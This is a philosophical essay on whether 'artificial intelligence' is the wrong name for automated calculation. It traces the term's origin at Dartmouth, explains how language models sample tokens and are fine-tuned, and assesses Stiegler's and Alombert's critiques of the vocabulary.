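# Is "artificial intelligence" the wrong name for automated calculation?

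## Where the name came from and what the systems do

"Artificial intelligence" (AI) names a branch of computer science that began in the 1950s. It has also become the everyday name for programs, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produce text, pictures and computer code on request. A group of philosophers, most of them French, think the name is a mistake. Bernard Stiegler, who died in 2020, wrote about how tools and media shape human thought. Anne Alombert, who teaches philosophy at the Université Paris 8, has continued his work into the period of chatbots. Both regard a computer as an automaton, a machine that runs by itself through operations fixed by its construction, program or training. It calculates by transforming symbols or numbers according to rules, without anyone or anything needing to interpret them. On this view, words such as "intelligence", "learning" and "agent" mislead people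 about what the machines do and who is responsible for the results.

People who defend the name usually reply that intelligence depends on what a system can achieve, regardless of what it is made of or whether it experiences anything. The term critics prefer is older than "artificial intelligence".

### How the field got its name

In 1952 the mathematician John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, began inviting papers for a collection. McCarthy wanted papers on intelligent machines. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any phrase that hinted at machine intelligence. They published the book in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. A number of contributors sent work on automata in the mathematical sense, meaning abstract devices that pass from one state to another by fixed rules. These included the logician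 Stephen Kleene, whose paper is the best known in the book. McCarthy was disappointed, but he later conceded in an interview with Nilsson (2007), *Oral History of John McCarthy*, that he had no right to complain about a volume that included Kleene's paper.

McCarthy chose an ambitious title, "artificial intelligence", for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. He wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that his purpose was "to nail the flag to the mast". In a book review from the late 1980s, *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that he also wanted to avoid "cybernetics", the study of feedback and control, so that he wouldn't have to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. "I had to call it something," he told Nilsson. He vaguely remembered hearing the phrase before but could never trace it. The editors of the Oxford English Dictionary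 have no example earlier than the workshop proposal, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*.

McCarthy wrote that proposal in August 1955 with Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 so that ten men could work together for two months, and they got half. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted in 2006) starts from the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to "simulate" it. *John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2012) quotes their definition of the problem as getting a machine to act in a way that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving".

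The careful wording ("simulate" and "if a human were") leaves open whether the machine would really be intelligent. The four men also expected their machines only to calculate. Under the first topic on their list, they wrote that if a machine can do a job, an "automatic calculator" can be programmed to simulate that machine. The open question for them was how much calculation could achieve, so pointing out that computers only calculate is no objection to the proposal. A critic has to show that the word "intelligence" requires something that no amount of calculation can provide.

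McCarthy himself later dropped the caution. When Nilsson spoke of using computers to "imitate" intelligence, McCarthy quarrelled with the verb. He wanted to make computers *be* intelligent, because he took intelligence to be the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them. (Alan Turing had approached the matter through imitation in 1950, in a paper that few of the early researchers seem to have read.)

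From the start, "artificial intelligence" had a rival in "complex information processing", Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's name for their field. They came to Dartmouth for only a few days, but they brought the Logic Theory Machine, one of the few working programs that anyone had to report on. Newell (1984), in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of Reports on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that McCarthy's term soon won despite continual grumbling. Newell liked the term and didn't join in, but Simon was less enthusiastic. In a passage dated 1996 in Man Without Qualities' *Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post, Simon wrote that his group had preferred "complex information processing" or "simulation of cognitive processes", and then noticed that the dictionary also defines "simulate" as to counterfeit or pretend. He concluded that it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase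 than to dispense with it". His trouble with "simulate" suggests that other names can have unwanted associations too.

Alombert has proposed an alternative anyway. Her list of publications at the Université Paris 8 includes a June 2023 article in the newspaper *L'Humanité* titled, in English, "There is no artificial intelligence: let us speak of digital automata to break with advertising ideologies!" She wants to return to the word that Shannon chose and McCarthy gave up, though she uses it more broadly than Kleene did, for any machine that runs by itself rather than a particular mathematical object. She favors the word for much the same reason McCarthy rejected it, which is that it does not imply intelligence.

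### What a language model computes

Large language models revived this quarrel. Engineers train them on text to assign probabilities to the next unit of text, and a chatbot generates everything it prints by repeating that operation.

The units, called tokens, are whole words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks. The program cuts the text it has so far into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions, then combines these numbers with billions of stored ones, called parameters, and produces a score for every token on the list. The parameters start out random and are set by training, not by programmers. During training, a procedure compares the network's prediction with the token that came next in some existing text and shifts each parameter slightly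 in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It does this over trillions of tokens.

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score $s_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Take the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on the", and suppose that only three tokens are in the running, with invented scores of 2 for "stove", 1 for "table" and 0 for "roof". At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the formula doubles every score first, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and "stove" pulls away from the others.

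| Candidate | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| table | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| roof | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The program now draws one token at random with these odds, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

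The chance that the program picks the favourite every time falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If twenty steps in a row had the odds in the table, it would happen in about 3 runs out of 10,000 at a temperature of 1, and in about 6 runs out of 100 at 0.5. Alombert (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, writes that ChatGPT calculates the most probable sequence of signs for a request, much as a phone completes a message, and that such algorithms always predict what is likeliest. Critics often give this description, and it would be roughly right for a model running at a temperature close to zero. At ordinary settings, less likely candidates come up often, and a long answer rarely consists only of favourites. The arithmetic alone does not settle whether a draw from a weighted list can count as something new.

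A model with no further training is a poor assistant because it continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be five more questions. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning. They have the model produce several answers to the same request, and a grader scores each one. The grader can be a person, another model, or an automated check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

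Suppose graders like stories in which odd things happen, and this training raises the score of "roof" from 0 to 3. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 9% to about 67%, even though no text about a kettle on a roof has been added to the existing ones. After this stage, the probabilities reflect what the graders rewarded rather than estimating what people would have written next. Alombert's claim that the models aim at the most likely expressions, based on averages of past ones, therefore describes the first stage of training better than the finished product. But her more basic point still holds, because reinforcement learning is entirely arithmetic and a model that has gone through it is still an automaton that calculates.

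The industry uses "agent" to mean a model that acts through tools in a loop. If someone asks for the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday, the model outputs a line in an agreed format, with the name of a search tool and the words to look up. An ordinary program detects the line, runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and its next output may be another search, an order to buy a ticket, or a reply to the user. The model outputs only tokens, but the program around it turns some of them into purchases, emails or deleted files, so a mistake can do more harm than a wrong sentence in a chat window.

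Alombert objects to both "learning" and "agent." She groups "machine learning" and "conversational agents" with smartphones and smart cities, as metaphors that credit devices with capacities people used to reserve for persons. She calls this anthropomorphism, which means describing or designing a machine as if it had human mental capacities. The engineers could have used duller terms, such as "parameter adjustment" and "tool loop," to describe the mechanics.

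### The critics' forerunners, and the pharmakon

The complaint predates chatbots, and Alombert takes it from two twentieth-century French philosophers. In 1958 Gilbert Simondon, who wrote on technical objects, attacked what he called the mythical representation of the robot. He argued that people picture the machine as a double of the human being, with a soul and a separate life, although people design, build and use it. Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of the life sciences who had supervised Simondon's thesis, returned to the theme in a 1980 lecture. He accepted that scientists may use the computer as a model of the brain. But he objected that advertising had taken over the metaphor, and that phrases like "artificial intelligence" now served to hide the people who make decisions behind the anonymity of the machine.

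The idea of the *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison, comes from Stiegler. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a remedy for weak memories. The king fears that citizens who rely on writing will instead stop exercising their memories and recite things they have not understood. Jacques Derrida and Stiegler both drew on this story, and Stiegler and Alombert use the word for any technique that can extend or damage the capacities it supports. Alombert argues that people once handed over remembering to writing and are now handing over expression to language models.

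She does not oppose the machines themselves. In Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine's *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a published conversation, she says that the technology could do good or harm, and that it becomes a poison when companies that seek only profit capture it. Her allies come from many fields. ArTeC's *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which she edited with Alban Leveau-Vallier and Baptiste Loreaux, has twenty contributions by philosophers, artists, computer scientists and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo. In his chapter, Leveau-Vallier asks what "AI" is the name of.

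### Three claims in one slogan

"AI does not exist", the short form of Alombert's 2023 headline, can mean that the machines lack intelligence, that the word has no meaning when applied to machines, or that the word does harm. People who use the slogan tend to switch between these claims, which need quite different support.

Whether the machines lack intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. If it is the ability to do certain things, as McCarthy held, it can be tested, and anyone who denies that the machines have it should name a task they will fail. If intelligence requires interpreting what one reads and writes, good test results do not settle the question. Alombert relies on this second definition when she says that the models produce their texts without any interpretation, reflection or checking.

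A stranger charge is that calling these systems intelligent is meaningless. In a conversation with colleagues, Alombert says that asking whether algorithmic systems are stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. Philosophers call this a category mistake, which means applying a predicate to something when it can be neither true nor false of that thing. But then nobody can say that the machines lack intelligence either, at least in the same sense of the word, because "this program is not intelligent" would be no truer than its opposite. Alombert is consistent about this when pressed. She explains that her book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity") is about the stupidity that the systems may bring about in a culture, and that she never meant the systems are stupid.

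McCarthy faced the same charge from the philosopher S. G. Shanker in the 1980s. In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy complained that he could not tell whether Shanker thought programs must remain worse than people at some activity, and he suspected that Shanker made no such claim. McCarthy seems to be right. Nothing a machine achieves could refute the chair comparison, so the comparison can't help anyone predict what machines will be able to do next year.

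Harm is independent of both, since an accurate word can do damage and a false one can be harmless, as with "sunrise", which gives hardly anyone wrong ideas about astronomy. Canguilhem's point about hidden decision-makers is about harm, as are two warnings from Alombert in a conversation with colleagues.

She says that people who treat machines as human will debate rights for robots when they should protect workers who lose their jobs, and will let AI "learn" from data when they should pay the people who produced it. These are predictions about what people will believe and do, so they need evidence from studies of people, which she doesn't offer.

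McCarthy, too, thought a name could steer people. He chose "artificial intelligence" to focus the attention of the workshop's participants, but he wrote that they had their own research agendas and were not much deflected from them. He thought the name worked better in 1958, when he and Minsky asked Jerry Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a laboratory and, as McCarthy remembered it, got enthusiasm instead of a blank stare. But he also told Nilsson that Wiesner had just committed to supporting six graduate students in mathematics and had no idea what to do with them.

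## Stiegler: human intelligence was always artificial, and calculation is only part of it

Stiegler starts with the word "artificial", whereas most people who dislike the phrase "artificial intelligence" object to "intelligence". In a lecture in Shanghai, Stiegler (2018) postulated that "all noetic intelligence is artificial". "Noetic" is his word for human thinking, which he believes has always depended on things people make, such as tools, pictures and writing. If he is right, being artificial can't distinguish a computer from a person. In *Automatic Society* (English translation 2016), he had already argued that algorithms take over only one part of thinking.

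### How artefacts form thinking

Stiegler borrows the idea of exosomatic evolution from Alfred Lotka, a mathematician who wrote on biology. Lotka held in 1945 that humans evolve largely by making organs outside their bodies. People make knives, for example, whereas other animals evolve sharper teeth. Stiegler dates the start of this process to about three million years ago, and noetic intelligence to about forty thousand years ago. He puts writing, the telescope, the calculating machine and today's AI in one series. Bishop (2022), in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*, summarizes Stiegler's view as being that artificiality is natural for human beings.

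Stiegler needs to explain how artefacts affect thinking, since a knife doesn't obviously change how its owner thinks. *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, a short statement of the book's argument, starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's analysis of memory. To understand a sentence, a listener has to remember its opening words until the end. Husserl called this primary retention, and he called remembering the sentence the next day secondary retention. Stiegler adds tertiary retention, which is memory stored outside the body, in a notebook, a recording or a database.

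Stiegler thinks stored memory affects even what people perceive. In *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* (2020), he told his students that each of them was hearing something different in what he said, because each had different memories to select with. Ross (2023), Stiegler's English translator, explains in the memorial lecture *Too Soon / Too Late* how sound recording made this noticeable. Someone who plays a record twice gets the same sounds but has a different experience the second time, so the listener must have changed. Books and recordings add to a person's memories in this way, and so help determine what that person notices next.

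Writing matters especially to Stiegler because it preserves an argument exactly. A reader can check each step of a geometrical proof and pass it to someone else to check again. Following Husserl, he thinks alphabetical writing made Greek geometry possible. He adds that artefacts condition thinking without determining it, and the same written page can help a reader think or let them avoid thinking.

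This is plausible as an account of how people come to think as they do. Many people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. The word "all" is harder to defend. People who can't write think perfectly well, and Stiegler accounts for them by counting language itself as a technique. But once language counts as an artefact, it is hard to imagine human thinking without artefacts, and the postulate is close to true by definition.

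He also uses "artificial" differently from McCarthy and his colleagues, who named the field. He means that artefacts helped to form the thinking, whereas they meant that engineers would build the thing that does it. Books help to form a mathematician who learns from them, but nobody builds the mathematician, so an engineer can accept Stiegler's postulate and still call only machines artificial. But the engineer would have to give up the picture of a natural human mind, complete in itself, that meets an artificial one from outside.

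### Analysis without decision

Stiegler told his Shanghai audience that algorithms are a "hypertrophy of the understanding". Hypertrophy is the overgrowth of an organ. "Understanding" is Kant's term, which Stiegler uses for the power to analyze and classify. He contrasts it with reason, which sets ends and decides. A bank's software can sort a million loan applications by how closely each resembles loans that went bad. Deciding whether the bank should refuse people credit because they resemble others requires reason.

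The division is more Stiegler's than Kant's. Stiegler describes the understanding as analytic and reason as synthetic, whereas Kant thought the understanding also does much of the combining. Kant also thought that concepts have nothing to work on without experience, and Stiegler says that algorithms operate outside any experience. By Kant's standard, algorithms would therefore fall short even of understanding. Stiegler's version can still be useful as a distinction between two jobs.

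Stiegler doesn't object to automated analysis itself. In Nanjing he granted that Google's charts of how often words occur together over decades or centuries help people understand. He worries that the analysis runs so fast that nobody deliberates about the results, and he says that reason gets "short-circuited". Signals in digital networks travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, which Stiegler puts at some four million times the speed of nerve impulses. One of his examples is Alan Greenspan, who had run the US central bank before the financial crisis of 2008. As Stiegler reads it, Greenspan's defense was that nobody could theorize any longer about an automated financial economy, so he had no responsibility to act.

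The four million figure is a poor measure of the problem because it compares signal speeds and leaves out how long decisions take. A chatbot can spend minutes on a hard question, and a bank can require an employee to review every refused loan, however fast its cables are. The Greenspan example is better evidence for Stiegler's worry because Greenspan could have deliberated and, on this reading, used automation as an excuse. Stiegler would probably welcome the bank's rule, since he said in Shanghai that algorithms could support deliberation if people redesigned the data structures and changed what the economy rewards.

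### A network that runs on its users' traces

Stiegler also thought that what people call AI had changed since the Dartmouth workshop. In Shanghai, he described a "reticular", or networked, AI that connects three and a half billion people to platforms and performs calculations on the traces they leave. He called these traces digital pheromones, after the chemicals ants use to mark trails. He had in mind Norbert Wiener's fear that cybernetics might produce a "fascist ant-state".

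Suppose someone watches a video to the end. The platform records this, compares it with the records of millions of other viewers, and shows the person what similar people watched next. The viewer's response becomes another record. Stiegler thinks that such loops shape people's expectations before they have formed any of their own, and that a platform can use the loops to steer its members individually. In a late essay for the Biennale Warszawa, he pointed out that a few platforms, based mainly in two countries, control the software and the databases. Calling this system a mind would draw attention away from those companies, much as Canguilhem had warned.

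The description suits the recommendation and advertising systems of the 2010s better than it suits chatbots. Stiegler died two years before ChatGPT appeared. Developers do train language models on traces, since they use text that people have written. But a finished model can run offline on a single computer, and some of its training may have come from automated checks that didn't involve users.

Nony (2024), in *Proletarianization of the Mind*, updates this account. Tertiary retention used to mean a person deliberately storing something, such as a note for a reader. Nony observes that machines now also record data for other machines to use, including synthetic data, which programs generate. She thinks this strips people of agency, because applications collect and analyze people's data before those people have recognized it as information. Her wider notion of a trace covers much of how developers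 train models today, but it makes the ant comparison less vivid, since many of these traces no longer come from the people whom the system steers.

Concluding that AI is only a network and therefore not a mind raises a deeper difficulty, because by Stiegler's own postulate, human thinking also forms from traces that other people left. Depending on traces therefore can't disqualify the machines, and the argument has to rest on the claim that they lack reason.

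### What Stiegler takes from Kevin Kelly

Stiegler drew on Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired* and an enthusiast for technology, to argue against the idea of superintelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in 2017 on his site The Technium, Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because it treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness. Nobody has managed to rank the intelligence of a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, he points out, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He thinks that there are many modes of cognition and that engineers will invent more, just as they invented a way of flying, with fixed wings and propellers, that no animal uses.

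This helps Stiegler in two ways. If intelligence has no single scale, machines can't be climbing toward a point where they overtake humanity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts and Stiegler thinks fanciful. And because Kelly also finds intelligence throughout living nature, Stiegler can ask what is special about human intelligence. His answer is that it depends on artefacts.

But Kelly's argument doesn't rule out superhuman machines. CITP Blog's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton, finds it unconvincing, and the trouble is easy to see. Give two systems A and B a score for each of *n* abilities. If

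$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and } a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one,}$$

then A comes out ahead however anyone weighs the abilities, as long as each has some weight. No ladder is necessary. To block this, Kelly has to add that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialized ones. That has aged badly. A single language model now translates, writes code and solves mathematical problems, often better than the separate programs that engineers used to build for each job. And even a real trade-off would only limit what a machine can do with given resources. It wouldn't guarantee that humans keep the lead in anything.

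Stiegler doesn't need this part of Kelly's argument, because he doesn't mind machines outperforming people. He asks why anyone would bother to make a car or a bow and arrow if it weren't faster than a human. He thinks people have always made artefacts for this purpose, and he complains that Kelly describes the process without recognizing it. Kelly lists deduction, spatial logic and long-term memory among the kinds of human thinking and says that people think with their whole bodies, not just their brains. Stiegler objects that this still leaves out what people make and store outside their bodies. He calls Kelly's modes of cognition "functions" and says that knowledge also requires faculties, which are social as well as psychological. He uses "faculty" to mean both a power of the mind and a division of a university, because human knowledge, unlike a squirrel's, involves people correcting one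 another's theories.

Kelly and Stiegler also disagree about bodies. Kelly expects that only something like living tissue could think much as humans do, because the material a mind is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do well in real time. Stiegler answers that the important thing about human bodies is their relation to death. He thinks this relation exists partly outside the body, in what the dead leave behind, such as the library of Trinity College Dublin. Kelly sees AI's chief asset as its alien way of thinking, while Stiegler sees AI as another organ that humans have made for themselves, as capable of harming them as the earlier ones.

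### A definition that seems to admit machines

In the same lecture, Stiegler defined intelligence, both natural and artificial, as "the accomplishment of a goal or an aim". He added that the goal need not be a conscious representation, so a plant or a bacterium can be intelligent, as he intended. Taken literally, the definition also includes a program that wins at chess, and it is close to the functional definitions that many AI researchers use. It therefore doesn't support Alombert's claim that machines only calculate.

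Stiegler could try to exclude the chess program by adding that a goal has to belong to something alive, and that winning is really the programmers' goal. The definition contains neither condition, and he doesn't argue for them in the lecture. One might infer them from other things he says there. He describes intelligence, with Aristotle, as what animates a living thing and orients its behavior, and he says that natural intelligence can't be stupid and can only fail, which ultimately means to die. A chess program has nothing like that at stake when it loses.

 

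His vocabulary suggests a simpler reading, that he changes what the word "intelligence" applies to more than he rejects it. Stiegler says that he prefers "organic" and "organological" to "natural" and "artificial". Organological intelligence belongs to living people together with their artefacts and institutions. A program is part of this whole, as a pen or a library is, and doesn't have to be intelligent on its own. Stiegler went on using "artificial intelligence" himself, both when discussing what it might do well and when describing the artificial stupidity, or loss of knowledge, that he feared from it. On his account, AI has existed for about forty thousand years, so he is hard to cite in support of the slogan that it does not exist.

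If we call people and their tools intelligent together, we need another word for how much a tool contributed. When a laboratory finds a new drug with the help of a model, the laboratory, its instruments and its software are intelligent together, whether the model did a hundredth of the work or nearly all of it.

### Systems that plan and choose methods

In Nanjing, Stiegler named AlphaGo as a technology that reproduces analytical understanding. The Google DeepMind program, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, fits his scheme well. One neural network proposed moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a search procedure compared possible continuations. People supplied the rules and the aim of winning.

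Agents built on language models fit Stiegler's account less easily. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow may draw up a plan, test the database, find nothing wrong, and write a small program to measure traffic instead. It has set itself a subgoal and switched methods. Stiegler says that nobody can delegate interpretation to an automated system, because interpretation means deciding between the possibilities that stored records open up. The agent appears to make this kind of decision when it uses its test results to choose what to try next.

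Stiegler can answer this with his claim that to choose means to "disautomatize", or break with what is automatic. But by that definition, an automaton can't choose no matter how it behaves. The distinction between understanding and reason is then true by definition, and we can't use it to predict which tasks a machine will fail.

Stiegler's argument is stronger when he limits reason to setting final ends. In Nanjing he tied reason to Kant's "kingdom of ends", an ideal community whose members never treat one another merely as means, and to the power to change the rules. The agent that revises its plan for the website doesn't evaluate whether the website should exist. This way of separating reason from what machines do is defensible wherever a person still supplies the final goal. But much human work also consists of choosing means to ends that somebody else has set, as a tax accountant does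 for most of the day. Even if Stiegler is right about reason, machines could still do most of what employers now pay intelligent people to do.

Philosophers who know Stiegler's work disagree about whether learning machines do more than calculate. Ross reports that Catherine Malabou changed her mind and now sees a creative dimension in machine learning, while Alombert and Giuseppe Longo hold that these are still just machines. Yuk Hui argues that learning machines no longer simply carry out a linear set of instructions, because they feed results back and improve their own model of decision-making. Ross declines to guess what Stiegler would have thought and returns to Stiegler's early idea of a memory that is written as it is read. When a person rereads a book, the reading changes the memory they will use to interpret what they read next.

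A language model usually works differently because its parameters stay fixed while it answers. But it reads its own earlier output as it writes, and developers can let it keep notes or train it again later. Engineers could narrow the difference further. Ross also connects human memory with desire, however, and a larger store of notes would not obviously give a model desire.

Stiegler can also defend his position with his social account of reason. He thinks written records expose conflicts of interpretation between peers, and that reason emerges as their interpretations converge. Machines may do some of the certifying, such as checking a proof line by line. Accepting a new category is a matter of interpretation, so he reserves it for people. But if reason belongs to a community that argues, one person alone doesn't have it either. Whether a machine can take part would then depend on how its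 contributions affect the argument and whether the people involved have the time and standing to reject them.

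## Alombert: digital automata, not thinking machines

Stiegler kept the phrase "artificial intelligence" but changed its meaning. Alombert accepts most of his account of how tools form thinking, but she would rather drop the phrase and the related terms used with it. She argues for this in the article *Panser la bêtise artificielle* (2023), whose title puns on *penser* (to think) and *panser* (to dress a wound), and again in *La face cachée de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the book *De la bêtise artificielle* (2025) and interviews. Four arguments recur in these works, and some are much better than others.

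### The words she rejects and the words she proposes

Alombert objects to the word "learning" almost as strongly as to "intelligence". In Université Paris 8's *Critique de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), the program of a colloquium they organized, she, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux said that digital technologies do not learn or invent, but only calculate, using masses of data that people have indexed. Éduscol's *Lettre d'information sur le numérique éducatif* (2025), a French newsletter for teachers, summarizes her argument in *Panser la bêtise artificielle* that a machine's memory records and stores, while a person's memory selects and interprets according to that person's history, feelings and situation. In place of "learning", she cites the mathematician Giuseppe Longo's term "revisable digital storage".

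"Storage" is a worse term than the one it replaces. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. Suppose engineers train a network on the sums of one million of these pairs, and it then adds the other 80 million correctly. A store can return only what someone put into it, and nobody put those 80 million sums in. Models do memorize some passages word for word, so "storage" describes part of what happens in training, but it leaves out the ability to handle new cases, which is why companies pay for training.

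Alombert objects to "conversational agent" for a different reason. In Alombert and colleagues' 2026 conversation, she describes a chatbot's user as facing an algorithmic reflection and mistaking it for somebody else, like Narcissus at the pool. She thinks that people who talk to each other also rely on a shared language that exists outside the two of them, whereas a chatbot's user is a customer with a product. This is partly why she would like chatbots to stop saying "I". The mirror comparison fits a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes, but it fits poorly when the chatbot finds an error in the user's proof, because a mirror can only show people what they put in front of it.

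Alombert's own terms include "digital automata", "computational automata" and, for systems such as ChatGPT, "interactive computational automata". They correctly describe machines that run by themselves and calculate. But they also describe a pocket calculator, which is interactive too, so a new reader wouldn't know which machines she meant. The Éduscol newsletter illustrates the difficulty. Its introduction adopts "computational automata", but a few pages later it explains that machine learning allows machines to learn from data.

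"Automated writing" is a more informative name. In her 2025 essay on collective intelligence, Alombert places language models in the long history of writing systems and says that they industrialize text production, as earlier machines industrialized manual work. Philippe Lemoine, one of the colleagues in the 2026 conversation, asked her how predicting the next word differs from forecasting a storm. She answered that a forecast doesn't produce the storm, whereas language technology also produces the language it predicts, and people then follow its suggestions.

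Alombert's term "automated writing" concedes that the models produce writing, although she denies that they speak, on the ground that people who could already speak wrote the programs. This concession means that an argument critics of AI often make, that simulated thinking is not thinking just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet, is harder for her to use. A generated sentence is a real sentence, which people can quote or misunderstand. She therefore has to identify something else that is missing, and she chooses interpretation. One model can now write the prompt for another, whose text becomes the prompt for the next, and nobody needs to read any of it.

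### Sitting, standing and calculating

Alombert compares asking whether an algorithm is intelligent to asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. Her argument needs three premises: words for posture make sense only for things that can take up a posture, words such as "intelligent" and "stupid" make sense only for beings with a mental life, and algorithms have no mental life. If all three are true, the question of whether an algorithm is intelligent has no answer.

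Alombert's argument depends almost entirely on the premise about mental life, which the chair analogy doesn't support. Everyone who knows the word "sit" agrees that chairs don't do it, but people who know the word "intelligent" disagree about whether it applies to programs, and they understand one another well enough to argue. If McCarthy was right that intelligence is the ability to do certain things, whether algorithms are intelligent is an ordinary question. Alombert may be right and McCarthy wrong, but she has to show this, and she assumes it in the analogy.

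Alombert's own vocabulary is evidence against her. "Calculate" used to mean something people did, and a "computer" was a person who did it for a living. She freely applies the verb to machines, yet in the same conversation she cites Simondon's observation that people don't calculate the way calculators do. People aren't electronic and don't use the same number system, so getting the same result doesn't prove that the same process produced it. If machines can properly be said to calculate in their own way, she needs to explain why they couldn't be intelligent in their own way.

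In the abstract of her talk for the 2024 colloquium at Université Paris 8, Alombert begins to explain what she calls the myth of AI by tracing it to the distinction between software and hardware. Computer scientists treat information as independent of whatever carries it, which makes it easy to suppose that thinking could be fully written out as formal rules and moved from a living body to an electronic device. Alombert considers this a new version of logocentrism, Derrida's name for a tradition that ranks meaning above the marks that carry it. She objects that the medium changes the mind that uses it, as alphabetic writing did.

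Unlike the chair example, this is an argument. It shows that human thinking depends on its media, but it doesn't rule out something else doing the same work in a different medium. At least one kind of work does transfer, since the same chess program can beat a person on two different phones.

Canguilhem, whom Alombert often cites, was more careful. In *The brain and thought*, a lecture at the Sorbonne, Canguilhem (1980) accepted the comparison between brain and computer as far as "thinking" means logic, calculation and reasoning. He thought the difference was that a computer doesn't want anything. He quoted Blaise Pascal, who built a calculating machine in the seventeenth century and wrote that its effects came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it did nothing to justify saying it had a will. Pascal went through fifty variations before he settled on a design. Canguilhem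 took this as proof of a conscious will to build, and he assumed that no machine could set out to build a machine.

Programs that write other programs have made the contrast less vivid than it was in 1980, though one can still ask who wanted them written. Canguilhem specifically denies that machines have a will, and he gives a reason. Alombert could say the same of computers, but she would then have to concede that computers can reason and give up her claim that the question of their intelligence makes no sense.

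### Whether there are two things to compare

Alombert also argues that there is no purely human intelligence, because people have always thought with tools, from chipped flints to ChatGPT. Human and artificial intelligence therefore aren't two separate things that can be compared. Alombert says we should instead study how digital surroundings affect minds.

The premise about tools, which is Stiegler's, is plausible enough, but the premise about comparison is false. One could give the same hundred tax returns to an accountant with a spreadsheet, to another with a spreadsheet and a language model, and to the model alone, and then count the errors. The counts would be useful even though neither accountant has a purely human intelligence. Alombert herself relies on such a comparison when she cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study on the "cognitive debt" of people who use ChatGPT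 to write. To say that they lose something, one has to compare them with people who write without it, or with themselves at an earlier time.

The argument about tools also conflicts with the chair analogy. If intelligence has always been artificial, the phrase "artificial intelligence" is redundant, whereas the chair analogy implies that it is nonsense. It can't be both in the same sense of "intelligence". Alombert could reconcile the two by reserving the word for people together with their tools, so that neither a brain nor a program had any intelligence alone. But then it would be as odd to call a person intelligent as to call a program intelligent, and she doesn't seem to want that. If she instead let the person in the partnership count as intelligent but not the program, she would bring back the distinction that the argument about tools was supposed to remove.

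Her distrust of comparisons is partly political. They usually treat a person as a system that takes in data and puts out results, and she asks why, if people are only calculating machines, anyone should hesitate to replace them. She suspects that the effort to make machines as "intelligent" as people can also be a way to make people as obedient as computers. Favier-Baron (2023) makes the related point in *Que fait l'Intelligence Artificielle à l'intelligence ?* that AI gives solid form to one interpretation of human cognition, which people then take as the reference for what is characteristically human.

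This could well happen in a school that grades only what software can measure. But an employer can replace a translator without any theory of the mind, as long as the software produces acceptable translations at a lower price. A careful comparison is more useful to the translators than to the employer, because it might show that the software mistranslates contracts.

Political comparisons can also be used to defend the idea that AI is intelligent. An open letter in the French magazine lundimatin attacks Cochoy for arguing that it is anthropocentric to deny AI an intelligence like our own, and for equating that denial with racism and speciesism. If the letter reports the argument fairly, Cochoy's argument begs the question as badly as the chair comparison does. Discrimination requires a victim, and whether AI can be wronged is part of what the two sides dispute.

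### The robot, the advertisement and the people who decide

In *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques*, Simondon (1958) attacked the "mythical representation of the robot." He wrote that the robot does not exist, and that it is no more a machine than a statue is a living being, which goes further than calling the representation exaggerated. He observed that educated people who would never attribute good or ill will to the figures in a painting still talk about machines that threaten humanity as if those machines had souls and intentions.

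Alombert uses this to criticize the open letter that Elon Musk and others published in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, to warn of "digital minds". She thinks the letter misstates the problem, though she doesn't deny that the technology is dangerous. In her view, an industry is automating intellectual work, not creating minds, and people should ask what this will do to them and their societies.

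If machines have no inner life, Simondon is right that it is a mistake to fear their hatred. But a program can still do damage without ill will, for example by maximizing a number its owners chose carelessly.

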